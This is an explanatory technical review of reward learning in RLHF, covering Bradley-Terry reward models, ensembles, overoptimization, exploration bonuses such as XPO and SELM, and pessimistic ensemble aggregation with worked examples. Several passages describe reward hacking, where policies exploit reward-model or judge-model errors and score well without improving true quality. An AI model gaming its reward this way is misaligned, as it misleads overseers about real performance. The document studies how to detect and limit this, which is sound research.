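# Reward-model ensembles and the robustness of learned rewards for exploration in RLHF

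## Learned rewards, ensembles and exploration: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its responses. Developers use it for qualities such as tact or harmlessness, where nobody can write down the one correct answer but most people can say which of two responses is better. The method turns those judgements into a numerical reward and trains the model to produce responses that score higher. Exploration methods get the model to try responses it would rarely produce, in the hope that some are better than anything in the original data. This works only if the reward is accurate for responses quite unlike the ones people judged.

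### From comparisons to a trained policy

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, describe the usual steps in RLHF. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on demonstrations of good responses. The fine-tuned model normally serves as the reference policy, where "policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a model viewed as a rule for choosing responses. The model then generates pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a labeller picks the better response in each pair.

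One of their examples comes from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. A person asks who the South African president is. One response is just the name Jacob Zuma. The other, which the person preferred, names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The label doesn't show whether the person preferred this response because it was correct, longer or hedged, and a network trained on many such labels could learn to reward any of these qualities.

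To get from picks to scores, most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. The reward model is a network that estimates r, usually a pretrained language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predicted probabilities, and a score of 4 can be interpreted only relative to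 other scores for the same prompt.

The next step trains the policy π to raise the average learned reward while paying a price for every departure from the reference policy:

maximise: average of r̂(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r̂ is the learned reward. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses sampled from the new policy π. It is zero when π matches the old policy π_ref and grows as π favours responses that were improbable under π_ref. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

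The exact solution to this objective gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r̂(x, y)/β). Smaller values of β therefore magnify errors in the reward model. If the model overrates one response by one point, that response's odds against a correctly scored rival are multiplied by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

Computing the exact solution would require summing over every possible response, so developers approximate it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses, scores them and updates the policy in small steps. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the exact solution so that the log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy serves as the reward, then fits the policy directly to the comparisons. DPO has no separate reward model, but its policy still implicitly defines a learned reward, which can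 be wrong in the same ways.

Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy's weights. It draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward, so a larger n means harder optimisation. To compare it with PPO, researchers long calculated its KL divergence from the reference policy as log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close when each response is very improbable, as whole paragraphs of text generally are.

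### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

When a policy trains against a fixed reward model, the learned reward usually keeps rising. The true reward, the quality that the reward model is supposed to estimate, rises with it for a while and then often starts to fall. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) describe this pattern, called overoptimization, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the two rewards change in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and they class overoptimization as a special case of specification gaming, or reward hacking. It also fits Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

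A reward model can have high held-out accuracy and still fail in this way. Held-out accuracy is the share of unseen comparisons that the reward model predicts correctly, and those comparisons come from the same source as its training data. Liu and colleagues point out that optimisation changes which responses need scoring, so the policy may produce text that was rare or absent in the data. Optimisation also favours responses with high scores, and a score can be high because the response is good or because the reward model overrates it.

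Suppose one response in 10,000 from the reference policy has an odd feature that people dislike but the reward model scores above everything else. About two comparisons in 10,000 will contain such a response. Even if the reward model misranks all of them, its held-out accuracy drops by only 0.02 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice. Best-of-100 returns such a response 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 about 10% of the time. At n = 12,500, the largest value that Coste and colleagues ran, this rises to 71%. By the formula above, that policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 8.4 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms).

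A robust reward is a learned reward that stays accurate on the responses an optimised or exploring policy produces, not only on held-out data. Robustness is relative to a policy. The reward in the example is fine for best-of-100 but close to useless for best-of-12,500. Robustness depends heavily on coverage, which is how well the collected data represents the responses another policy would produce. Models write differently, so the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) advises that preference data from a closely related model is more robust where optimisation needs it.

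More data helps, but it may help slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study an idealised case in which the true reward of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Labellers supply M comparisons, and the policy may diverge from the reference policy by at most K nats. The gain in true reward can then be no more than

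s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to the prompt at hand. The K term limits how far a policy so close to the reference policy can concentrate on the best responses. The M term comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, the labels contain no information about any others, and the best of N normal draws lies only about s · √(2 log N) above the average. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the divergence budget should grow with the logarithm of pM. To double the budget, developers would roughly have to square the number of comparisons.

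Two of the theorem's assumptions are important for exploration. The first is that the rewards are independent, so a label on one response carries no information about similar responses, whereas a reward model is meant to generalise between them. The second is that the experimenter chooses the pairs without knowledge of the rewards. An exploration method uses earlier labels to choose later pairs, so the theorem does not rule out that it could do better.

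### Ensembles and the doubt they measure

Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between human annotators at 60–75%, and their own reward models reached accuracy in the same range on validation data. Such accuracy is hard to interpret because it can reflect noisy labels, a reward model that has learned too little, or both. If a quarter of the validation labels were wrong at random, for example, a perfect reward model would match only 75% of them.

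Rater noise is the variation in labels when different people, or the same person on different days, judge the same pair. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more labels could remove it. Only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to explore. Once many raters have split evenly on a pair, another comparison of it adds almost nothing, but comparing two responses of an unfamiliar kind for the first time may add a lot.

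Labels can also be wrong in a consistent direction. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in its research agenda *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, separates label error, which comes from the limits of human judgement, from the reward model's generalisation error. Its examples of hard cases include complex code and scientific analyses that take people too long to check. If raters regularly approve code with a hidden fault, collecting ten times as many labels from them only makes the reward model more confident in its high scores for that code.

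A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is a reward-model ensemble, several reward models whose scores developers combine. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same comparisons with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which affects the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. The five models should give similar scores where the comparisons determine the reward, and more varied scores where they don't, because each network generalizes differently there. Some of the raw spread is meaningless because each model's scores can be shifted by an arbitrary constant, so it makes sense to put the models on a common scale before comparing them.

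Developers can then train the policy on the ensemble's average score, its lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The last two are forms of pessimism, which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) defines as assigning a lower effective reward where the reward model is uncertain. Pessimism is meant to keep optimisation away from responses whose high scores might be errors.

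The weakness of an ensemble is that all five networks can make the same mistake. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found ensembles significantly more robust than single reward models, but errors that all the members shared still carried over to the policy. Assistants tuned for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and summarisers tuned for factuality wrote summaries that were too short. In the South African example, every member trains on the same label, and if each ends up rewarding length, the ensemble's confidence in long answers will be high.

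### Passive and active exploration

Any policy that samples at random explores a little. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) call this passive exploration when the responses for comparison come from the current policy and nothing encourages variety. If the reference policy gives the best response a tiny probability, that response rarely appears, so nobody labels it and its probability stays tiny. They prove that even with two possible responses, an online version of DPO can need a number of rounds exponential in 1/β to overcome this problem.

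Active exploration deliberately favours rare or uncertain responses. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives its general form as the usual objective plus a bonus G(π), weighted by α. Xie and colleagues add a term to the DPO objective that encourages exploration using the policy's own probabilities. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) instead guide exploration with an epistemic neural network, which models uncertainty about the reward, and update the reward model as new choices arrive.

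Optimism raises the estimated reward of uncertain responses so that the policy tries them, while pessimism lowers it. The same disagreement within an ensemble can count in a response's favour, because labelling the response would be informative, or against it, because its score may be an error.

Exploration also tends to weaken the other safeguard, the KL penalty. Xie and colleagues concentrate on small values of β because a heavy penalty would hold the policy close to the reference policy and keep it from producing anything new. But when β is small, an error of one point in the reward can multiply a response's odds by thousands. Whether exploration is a sensible risk depends on what happens to a response after the policy produces it.

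### Who labels the explored responses

In the simplest setup, developers collect comparisons once, train a reward model on them and freeze it, then use it to score each explored response. If a bad response scores well, training reinforces it, and no later label corrects the mistake. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, ran into this problem in video games when they trained a reward predictor only on comparisons from the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long volleys. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) makes much the same point about language models, that a finite dataset from one policy is unlikely to support accurate estimates for every prompt and response.

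Exploration against a fixed reward model can help find high-scoring responses, but it cannot reduce uncertainty about quality because it provides no new information about it. Optimism, which favours responses with uncertain rewards, is therefore hard to defend in this setting, since the uncertainty is never resolved.

Exploration has a different effect when people label what it finds. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) used a method they call iterated online RLHF. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, mixed the new comparisons with the old, trained new reward models and policies, and repeated the cycle. They hypothesized that the newer policy would supply examples at the top of the score range, where the reward model was poorly calibrated. Crowdworkers clearly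 preferred the resulting models to ones trained without the online data. Because the exploration was passive, this result supports collecting fresh labels but provides little evidence about exploration bonuses.

Fresh human labels are expensive and go out of date. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes developers repeating the cycle every week with newly trained models. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of chat models in production, reward models predicted preferences in later, unseen batches with only about 55–60% accuracy for static chats and 50–55% for interactive ones. Guessing would give 50%. New labels also correct errors only around the responses that people compare, and only as far as those people judge well.

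Because of the cost, many teams use a fixed automated labeller, either a language model acting as judge or an existing reward model. From the outside this looks the same as the human version. Explored responses get new labels, the dataset grows, and the reward model trains again. The difference shows up when one splits the error of the learned reward in two:

true reward − learned reward = (true reward − labeller's reward) + (labeller's reward − learned reward)

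New labels shrink only the second bracket. Better exploration can even make matters worse, because it brings the learned reward closer to the labeller's, including its mistakes, and may find responses that exploit those mistakes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) warns that the reward inherits the judging model's blind spots and that a policy can learn to pander to the judge. The first bracket is not zero for human labellers either, but developers can give them more time, better instructions or expert colleagues, whereas a fixed network keeps the same errors in every round.

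Many research papers blur this distinction for a good practical reason. Both *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) and Aouad and colleagues take their labels from a gold reward model, a larger reward model that stands in for the true reward. In these experiments the first bracket is zero by construction, so the automated labeller behaves like an ideal human one. When the same training loop is used in a real product, the first bracket may not be zero. If the developers also use the labeller to evaluate the finished policy, any exploitation of its errors will look like progress.

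Whether the reward must be robust before exploration starts, or can become more robust through exploration, depends on the source of feedback. With a fixed reward model, it seems the reward must be robust from the start. With fresh human labels, exploration might help make the reward robust, provided that the labels arrive before the policy has exploited the reward model's errors much. With a fixed automated labeller, the labeller itself must be robust.

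## What proofs about exploration assume of the reward

Judging a response is often easier than producing one. For example, a person can check a proof they could never have found. A model that keeps proposing unusual responses and learning from people's judgments might therefore eventually do better than the people who train it. Xie and colleagues give this as the reason to want exploration in RLHF, and they see the number of labels it takes as the main obstacle. Their proofs therefore concern how many labeled comparisons a method needs before its policy is close to the best one available.

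### When random sampling is too slow

Proposition 2.1 in their paper is a negative result about online DPO. In each round, online DPO samples two responses from the current policy, has a labeller compare them, adds the comparison to the dataset and refits the policy. The proof uses a prompt with two possible responses. The true reward is 1 for the better response and 1/2 for the other, and the reference policy produces the better one with probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)).

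In most rounds both samples are the worse response. Because this compares a response with itself, the DPO loss is the same for every policy, and the reference policy remains a valid solution. There is about a 37% chance that this happens in all of the first 1/(2ε) rounds. If it does, training has made no progress, and the policy still falls short of the best achievable objective by at least 1/8.

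The proposition covers values of β below about 0.087. Online DPO can waste ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 260 at β = 0.02, 134,000 at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005. These rounds are wasted because the labeller, who makes no systematic mistakes, is never asked about the better response.

This is a worst case, and the reference policy in the proof gets worse as β shrinks. At β = 0.01, it produces the better response about four times in a million. For any fixed reference policy, the typical wait for that response depends on ε, not β. β determines whether such a rare response is worth having. Moving all the probability onto it adds a KL penalty of β · log(1/ε), which is 1/8 here, and raises the reward by 1/2. With the same reference policy and a much larger β, the penalty would cancel the gain, and staying close to the reference policy would be the right choice.

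*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) appears to contradict this. It claims that under a KL penalty a learner can sample from the policy that looks best on current estimates, without an exploration bonus. It builds on earlier proofs that the total shortfall over T rounds can grow as slowly as log T. Both results can be true. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy never gives a response more than exp(1/β) times its reference probability, so the reference policy always has some chance of producing the responses the best policy favors. A bound for large T can rely on that chance, but at β = 0.01 the factor is e¹⁰⁰, which is too large for the bound to help in any practical number of rounds.

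So the need for deliberate exploration depends on how small β is relative to the scale of the reward. Xie and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their experiments, which is above the proposition's limit if rewards span one point. If rewards span ten points, the penalty is as weak as β = 0.01 would be on the one-point scale.

### How XPO explores

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) is the remedy that Xie and colleagues propose. It starts from the reference policy with an empty dataset and repeats four steps:

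1. Draw a prompt x and generate two responses, one from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
2. Have the labeller choose the better response.
3. Add the comparison to the dataset.
4. Take as the next policy the π that minimises

DPO loss on all comparisons so far + α · Σ log π(ỹ | x)

The sum runs over every response ỹ sampled from the reference policy so far, and α sets the strength of the optimism. After the last round, the algorithm returns whichever of its policies has the highest KL-regularised reward. The paper suggests estimating this reward with validation data, so the final choice also needs a reliable measure of quality.

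With α = 0 this is nearly online DPO. A positive α favours policies that give the reference policy's responses lower probability, and since probabilities add up to one, that probability has to go to something else. It is not obvious why this counts as optimism. The explanation comes from an identity that the best KL-regularised policy π* satisfies:

β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y) − V*(x)

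Here r is the true reward and V*(x) is the highest KL-regularised reward that any policy can achieve on the prompt. When the comparisons have more or less settled the reward of an ordinary response, a policy that gives that response a lower probability implies a higher V, meaning that something considerably better is available. Many policies fit the comparisons about equally well, and the added term selects one that implies there is still a lot to gain.

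In the two-response example, if both responses in the first round are the worse one, the DPO loss is the same for the reference policy and the optimal policy, the only two candidates in the proof. The added term favours the optimal policy because that policy gives the worse response less probability. XPO then almost certainly samples the better response in the second round, and the labeller gets to compare it.

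The usual argument for optimism is that trying an unfamiliar response is useful whether or not it is as good as hoped, because if it isn't, the label corrects the estimate. That correction requires a labeller who recognises a bad response.

Drawing the second response from the reference policy also matters to the proof. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop the algorithm from exploring properly when β is small, even if the reference policy has good coverage. Their experiments, however, drew both from the current policy and set α to zero in the last of three rounds, so the theorem is a guide to those experiments but doesn't strictly cover them.

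### The theorem and its conditions

Theorem 3.1 bounds how far XPO's final policy can fall short of the best one. It assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward r, and that total rewards lie between 0 and some R_max. It also assumes that Π, the class of policies training can choose from, contains the best KL-regularised policy, and that every policy in Π keeps each response's probability within a factor of exp(V_max/β) of its probability under the reference policy. Developers can measure and control the constant V_max.

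The bound also depends on coverability. For a single prompt, the coverability coefficient is

C_cov(Π) = min over μ of [ max over π in Π and all y of π(y|x) / μ(y|x) ]

The coverability coefficient C_cov is the smallest C for which some fixed distribution μ gives every response at least 1/C of the probability that any policy in the class gives it. Unlike coverage, which describes data already collected, coverability describes whether one good source of data could exist for the whole class. The algorithm doesn't need to know μ. In the two-response example, C_cov is at most 2 because μ can split its probability evenly, even though the reference policy gives the better response a probability of only ε. For a class of k policies, C_cov is at most k, since μ can be their average. If the class included every possible policy, C_cov would equal the number of possible responses and the bound would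 be useless. The bound is informative only when the policies overlap a great deal, and the theorem doesn't give a value of C_cov for a real language model.

With a suitable α, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall after T rounds is at most a constant times

(V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) · √( C_cov(Π) · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²(T) / T )

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. Ignoring the logarithms, halving the shortfall takes about four times as many labels. The important feature is that exp(1/β) does not appear. Earlier guarantees for passive exploration depend on how well the reference policy covers the class, and that quantity can be as large as exp(V_max/β).

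The factor exp(2R_max) arises because the reward is learned from choices. A response whose reward is five points higher wins 99.3% of comparisons and one whose reward is six points higher wins 99.8%, so telling the two gaps apart takes very many labels. Xie and colleagues regard this factor as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. The theorem also assumes that step 4 finds the true minimum. The added term makes that problem non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder as β approaches zero. The theorem therefore bounds the number of labels but not the amount of computation.

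### Where the reward has to be right

Like DPO, XPO learns a reward only implicitly, through its policy. The theorem requires the labeller to be accurate, but it allows the learned reward to start out badly wrong about unusual responses, since the purpose of exploring is to correct such errors.

In the theorem, the same true reward r determines both the probability of each label and the objective used to judge the final policy. A label on a strange response therefore gives evidence, possibly noisy but without systematic error, about that response's real quality. This has to hold for every pair the algorithm might generate, including garbled text, unfamiliar styles of argument and code that no labeller has seen before.

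The proof splits the shortfall into two parts, the amount by which the policy overestimates the attainable value and the error of its implicit reward on its own responses. Optimism deals with the overestimate. Coverability limits how often the policy can move to responses unlike its earlier ones, so the error on new responses can be bounded using the error on past comparisons, which is small because the policy has been fitted to the labels. The assumption is needed because, if the labels reflected some other reward, the same steps would show that the policy is accurate about that reward instead.

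Some automated labellers also break the assumption. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response is certain to win only if its reward is infinitely higher than the other response's. If a reward model labels pairs by always picking the response it scores higher, the winner is certain, so no reward with a finite R_max can reproduce its label probabilities.

Recent theory has relaxed a neighbouring assumption. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, observe that existing guarantees for KL-regularised learning need the true reward, or the true value function, to be among the candidates that the learner considers. They allow for a class of candidates that is too simple. Their measure of the problem, for the single-step case, is

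ζ² = min over R in the class of [ max over all x and y of (R(x, y) − r(x, y))² ]

Hong and colleagues' bounds contain terms for ζ, and their main guarantees require the learner to know ζ in advance, because it goes into the exploration bonus. ζ is a maximum over all prompts and responses, however improbable, so it can't be determined from held-out accuracy. They also assume that the learner observes the true reward plus noise that averages to zero. Their result therefore covers a network that cannot represent the reward, but not a labeller whose judgements are consistently biased.

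### When the labeller has a different reward

Suppose that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, but with a reward r′ in place of the true reward r. The labels could come from a fixed reward model, a language model acting as judge, or people who share a bias. A guarantee like Theorem 3.1 then applies to r′, and we can work out what it implies for r.

Let J_r(π) be the average of r under a policy π, minus β times the KL divergence of π from the reference policy. Let p* be the best policy for the true reward, and let p be the policy that training produces, which is within e of optimal for r′.

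Begin by adding and subtracting the labeller's objective for both policies:

J_r(p*) − J_r(p) = [J_r(p*) − J_r′(p*)] + [J_r′(p*) − J_r′(p)] + [J_r′(p) − J_r(p)]

The middle bracket is at most e. No policy beats p by more than e under r′, and that includes p*.

In each outer bracket, the two terms concern the same policy, so their KL penalties cancel and only the rewards remain. The first bracket is the average of r − r′ under p*, and the last is the average of r′ − r under p. This gives

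J_r(p*) − J_r(p) ≤ e + E_p*[r − r′] + E_p[r′ − r]

where E_p means the average over prompts and over responses drawn from p. Adding a constant to r′ for a given prompt changes nothing, since it lowers one error term and raises the other by the same amount.

The term E_p*[r − r′] is large when the labeller underrates good responses. A labeller who marks down an original proof because they can't follow it increases this term. Exploration may well find the proof, but training on the low label then makes the policy less likely to produce it.

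The other error term, E_p[r′ − r], is large when the labeller overrates the responses that the trained policy produces. Training tends to increase this term because it selects p for scoring well under r′, which favours responses the labeller overrates. It does not affect the first term in this way, since p* depends only on the true reward.

To see what exploration adds, suppose ordinary responses to a prompt have a reward of 1 under both r and r′. One strange response has a true reward r of 0 but a labeller's reward r′ of 2, and the reference policy produces it once in a million samples. With β = 0.05, the best policy for r′ gives the strange response a probability of 99.8%, so the overrating term is almost exactly 2. The real shortfall is about 1.7, made up of 1 point of lost reward and 0.7 of KL penalty.

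Online DPO would probably never reach that point. While its policy stays close to the reference policy, 10,000 rounds with two samples each have only about a 2% chance of including the strange response. Online DPO misses the flaw for the same reason that it misses the better response in Proposition 2.1. An algorithm whose guarantee doesn't depend on the reference policy's coverage loses this accidental protection. It finds the strange response sooner, the labels favour that response, and e shrinks as the theorem guarantees while the true reward falls sharply.

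If the labeller is as reliable on unusual responses as on ordinary ones, the overrating term stays small even under wider exploration, and exploring is worth the effort. If r′ is within ζ of r on every response, the total shortfall is at most e + 2ζ, however widely the policy explores.

Developers usually know only m, the average error on ordinary responses. The assumption of bounded density ratios then limits the overrating term to exp(V_max/β) · m. With V_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000. For a labeller with an average error of 0.001, the bound is about 22, which is uninformative if rewards run from 0 to 1.

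### Related exploration bonuses

Two other groups arrived at nearly the same algorithm as XPO at about the same time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, call theirs SELM and begin with an explicit reward model. They choose the r that maximises

α · max over y of r(x, y) − (loss on the comparisons)

If two reward models fit the comparisons equally well, this method selects the one with the higher maximum reward. The response that receives this reward is either very good or in a region where the data provides little information, and feedback on it shows which. The method is therefore optimistic in the same way as an upper confidence bound, but it doesn't need an ensemble to measure the uncertainty.

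To turn this into an objective for a language model, Zhang and colleagues measure the peak relative to the average reward of the reference policy's responses, and they add a KL penalty. Replacing the reward with the policy's log-ratio, as DPO does, leaves

maximise: −(DPO loss) − αβ · E_ref[log π(y|x)]

where E_ref is the average over responses from the reference policy. Apart from scaling, this is XPO's added term. The procedure around it differs. SELM generates one new response per prompt, has an automated ranker compare it with the two responses already in the dataset, and keeps the best and the worst. The trained policy then becomes the reference policy for the next iteration. The KL penalty thus limits each step, but it no longer ties the final policy to the original model.

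Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, derive their method, VPO, from the value of a reward function. Let J*(r) be the highest KL-regularised reward that any policy could get if r were correct. VPO chooses the reward function that minimises

(loss on the comparisons) − sign · α · J*(r)

When new labels keep arriving, the sign is +1, and the method favours reward functions that predict high reward. With a fixed dataset, the sign is −1, which makes the same formula pessimistic.

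Adding 10 to every score for a prompt raises J*(r) by 10 without changing how well r fits the comparisons, so training could increase the bonus forever and learn nothing. Cen and colleagues therefore require the average reward to be zero under a fixed "calibration policy", π_cal. With this constraint, J*(r) equals −β times the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses from π_cal, and the online version pushes the policy away from π_cal. If π_cal is the reference policy, the result is again the term in XPO and SELM. Cen and colleagues prove their guarantees for linear reward functions. Xie and colleagues report that those guarantees depend exponentially on the KL coefficient and that their own do not.

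### Do the bonuses really favour rare responses?

Li, Oh and Li (2025) argue in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that existing bonuses of this kind are not optimistic. They call a bonus optimistic if it pushes a response's probability up more strongly the rarer the response has been under past policies. Formally, the derivative of the bonus with respect to the current policy's probability of a response must fall as the response's past probability rises. In practice, they use the reference policy to represent past policies.

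Their Lemma 3.1 concerns the bonus max over π of J_r(π), with r now the learned reward, which is VPO's J*(r) without the calibration constraint. Under KL regularisation this maximum has an exact form:

β · log Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Substituting β · log(π/π_ref) for r turns the sum into Σ π(y|x), which is 1, so its logarithm is zero. The bonus vanishes, and training with it gives the same policies as training without it. The algebra is correct, but it describes a case that Cen and colleagues had ruled out by calibration. Without calibration, the bonus depends only on the constant that comparisons leave undetermined, and that constant doesn't affect the policy.

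The lemma does not apply to XPO, because XPO's added term, a sum of log π over responses from the reference policy, does not cancel. Minimising this term is the same, up to a constant, as increasing the KL divergence from the reference policy to π. The term also passes Li and colleagues' test for optimism, because the mixed derivative of −π_ref · log π is −1/π, which is always negative.

Their own paper supports this. It attributes the vanishing formula to SELM and VPO, but later lists the bonus that SELM and XPO actually use as a valid special case of its new framework. An appendix explains that SELM avoids the problem by subtracting the reference policy's reward. It criticizes VPO's implementation for using rejected responses in place of samples from π_cal, since nothing ensures that their average reward is zero. The only objection to XPO is that its derivation relies on the logarithm in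 the KL divergence and doesn't extend to other penalties. The abstract's claim that existing bonuses often fail is therefore much too broad if taken to include XPO.

The corrected version, the General Exploratory Bonus, makes the reward inside the bonus depend on the reference policy, which counteracts the pull towards common responses. Under a KL penalty it reduces, apart from constants, to

β · E_ref[u(π(y|x))]

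where u can be any function that decreases as π(y|x) rises and stays above 1. Li and colleagues try 2 − π, 1/π and 1 + arctanh(1 − π), and choosing u = 1 − log π gives the term in XPO and SELM. The framework also works with other measures of divergence, for which the uncorrected bonus can actively pull the policy back towards the reference policy. Their Theorem 4.2 establishes that the derivative has the right sign. It doesn't bound the number of labels needed, as Theorem 3.1 does for XPO.

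All these bonuses use rarity under the reference policy as a substitute for uncertainty about the reward. This takes little compute but is crude, since a string of random characters is rare yet clearly a bad answer. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that such bonuses usually involve averages over a policy's own responses, which are hard to estimate from past data with limited coverage. An ensemble's disagreement measures uncertainty more directly, but it also misses the labeller's errors, and none of these objectives has a term for them.

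Those errors matter in practice because the experiments used models to label the responses: a preference model for XPO, a small ranking model called PairRM for SELM, and a reward model for the General Exploratory Bonus. Any guarantee that carries over to these runs concerns the reward implied by the labelling model. How well the policies do under the true reward also depends on the two error terms, which the proofs do not bound.

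## What proofs about caution guarantee

The proofs for exploration rely on later labels to correct the learned reward where it overrates a response. Often there are no later labels, such as when developers have only a fixed set of comparisons, or have spent their labelling budget and need to settle on a final policy. Pessimism suits these situations, and the proofs about it bound how much a policy can lose because the data left the reward uncertain.

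### Three rules for combining an ensemble

Coste and colleagues compared three ways of turning the scores of several reward models into one reward for training:

- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimization
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization

The mean does not penalize disagreement, although averaging does cancel some of the errors that only one member makes. Under worst-case optimization, one member's low score is enough to give a response a low reward. The variance penalty lowers the reward more gradually as disagreement grows, and λ sets the penalty's strength.

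Both the minimum and the variance penalty need the members' scores to be on a common scale. Otherwise, a member whose scores all happened to be ten points lower than the others' would set the minimum for every response.

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. They represent uncertainty about a response's reward as a probability distribution p over its possible values. For an ensemble of K reward models, p assigns each model's score a probability of 1/K. They then ask what single number r̃ should replace the reward in the usual KL-regularised objective.

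For the pessimistic answer, they imagine an adversary who can replace p with another distribution Q to make the average reward low, but who pays for the change:

r̃ = min over Q of [ E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) ]

With an ensemble, the adversary can only shift weight between scores that the members actually gave. The best choice of Q is

Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / Z, where Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)]

so low scores gain weight at the expense of high ones. Taking logarithms gives log(Q*/p) = −r/β − log Z. The cost β · KL(Q* ‖ p) is therefore −E_Q*[r] − β · log Z, and when we add it to the average reward E_Q*[r], the two averages cancel:

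r̃ = −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

If β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change p, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, changing p costs nothing, all the weight moves to the lowest score, and the formula gives the minimum. In between, an expansion in powers of 1/β begins

r̃ = mean − variance/(2β) + …

The remaining terms vanish when p is a normal distribution, so the variance penalty is then exact, with λ = 1/(2β). This gives developers a default for λ, which they would otherwise have to tune. It is only a default because β limits both how far the policy moves from the reference policy and how far the adversary moves from p. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for both limits for simplicity and acknowledge that the two values could differ.

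Reversing both minus signs gives an optimistic formula:

r̃ = β · log E_p[exp(r/β)]

When the reward is known, the best policy multiplies a response's reference probability by exp(r/β). When the reward is uncertain, one can average those multipliers over p, the distribution of possible rewards. The reward that would produce the averaged multiplier is β log E_p[exp(r/β)]. The exponential gives high scores more weight, so this reward is never below the mean. For a normal distribution, it equals the mean plus variance/(2β).

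The same disagreement can thus be a penalty or a bonus of the same size. Hahami and colleagues present the optimistic version as a consequence of Bayesian reasoning and don't call it an exploration bonus, though it has the form of one. The derivation doesn't involve labels, and the formula would raise the reward of an uncertain response even if nobody were ever going to label it. Whether to add or subtract the variance depends on what happens to the response next, which isn't part of either formula.

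### An example with five reward models

Suppose five reward models score three responses to a prompt. Response A gets 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. Response B gets 3, 3, 3, −1 and −1. Response C gets 2 from all five, although its true reward is −1. With β = 1, and therefore λ = 0.5, the rules give these values:

| Rule | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.40 | 2.00 | C |
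| Minimum | 0.90 | −1.00 | 2.00 | C |
| Variance penalty | 1.00 | −0.52 | 2.00 | C |
| Exact pessimistic formula | 1.00 | −0.11 | 2.00 | C |
| Variance bonus | 1.00 | 3.32 | 2.00 | B |
| Exact optimistic formula | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 | B |

The variance here is the sum of squared deviations divided by 5, which is 3.84 for B. Hahami and colleagues divide by 4, which raises B's variance to 4.8 and lowers its penalised value to −1.0 but doesn't change the ranking.

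The exact pessimistic value for B is −0.11. The adversary puts 97% of the weight on the two low scores, which lowers the average to −0.89, and the penalty for changing the weights adds 0.78.

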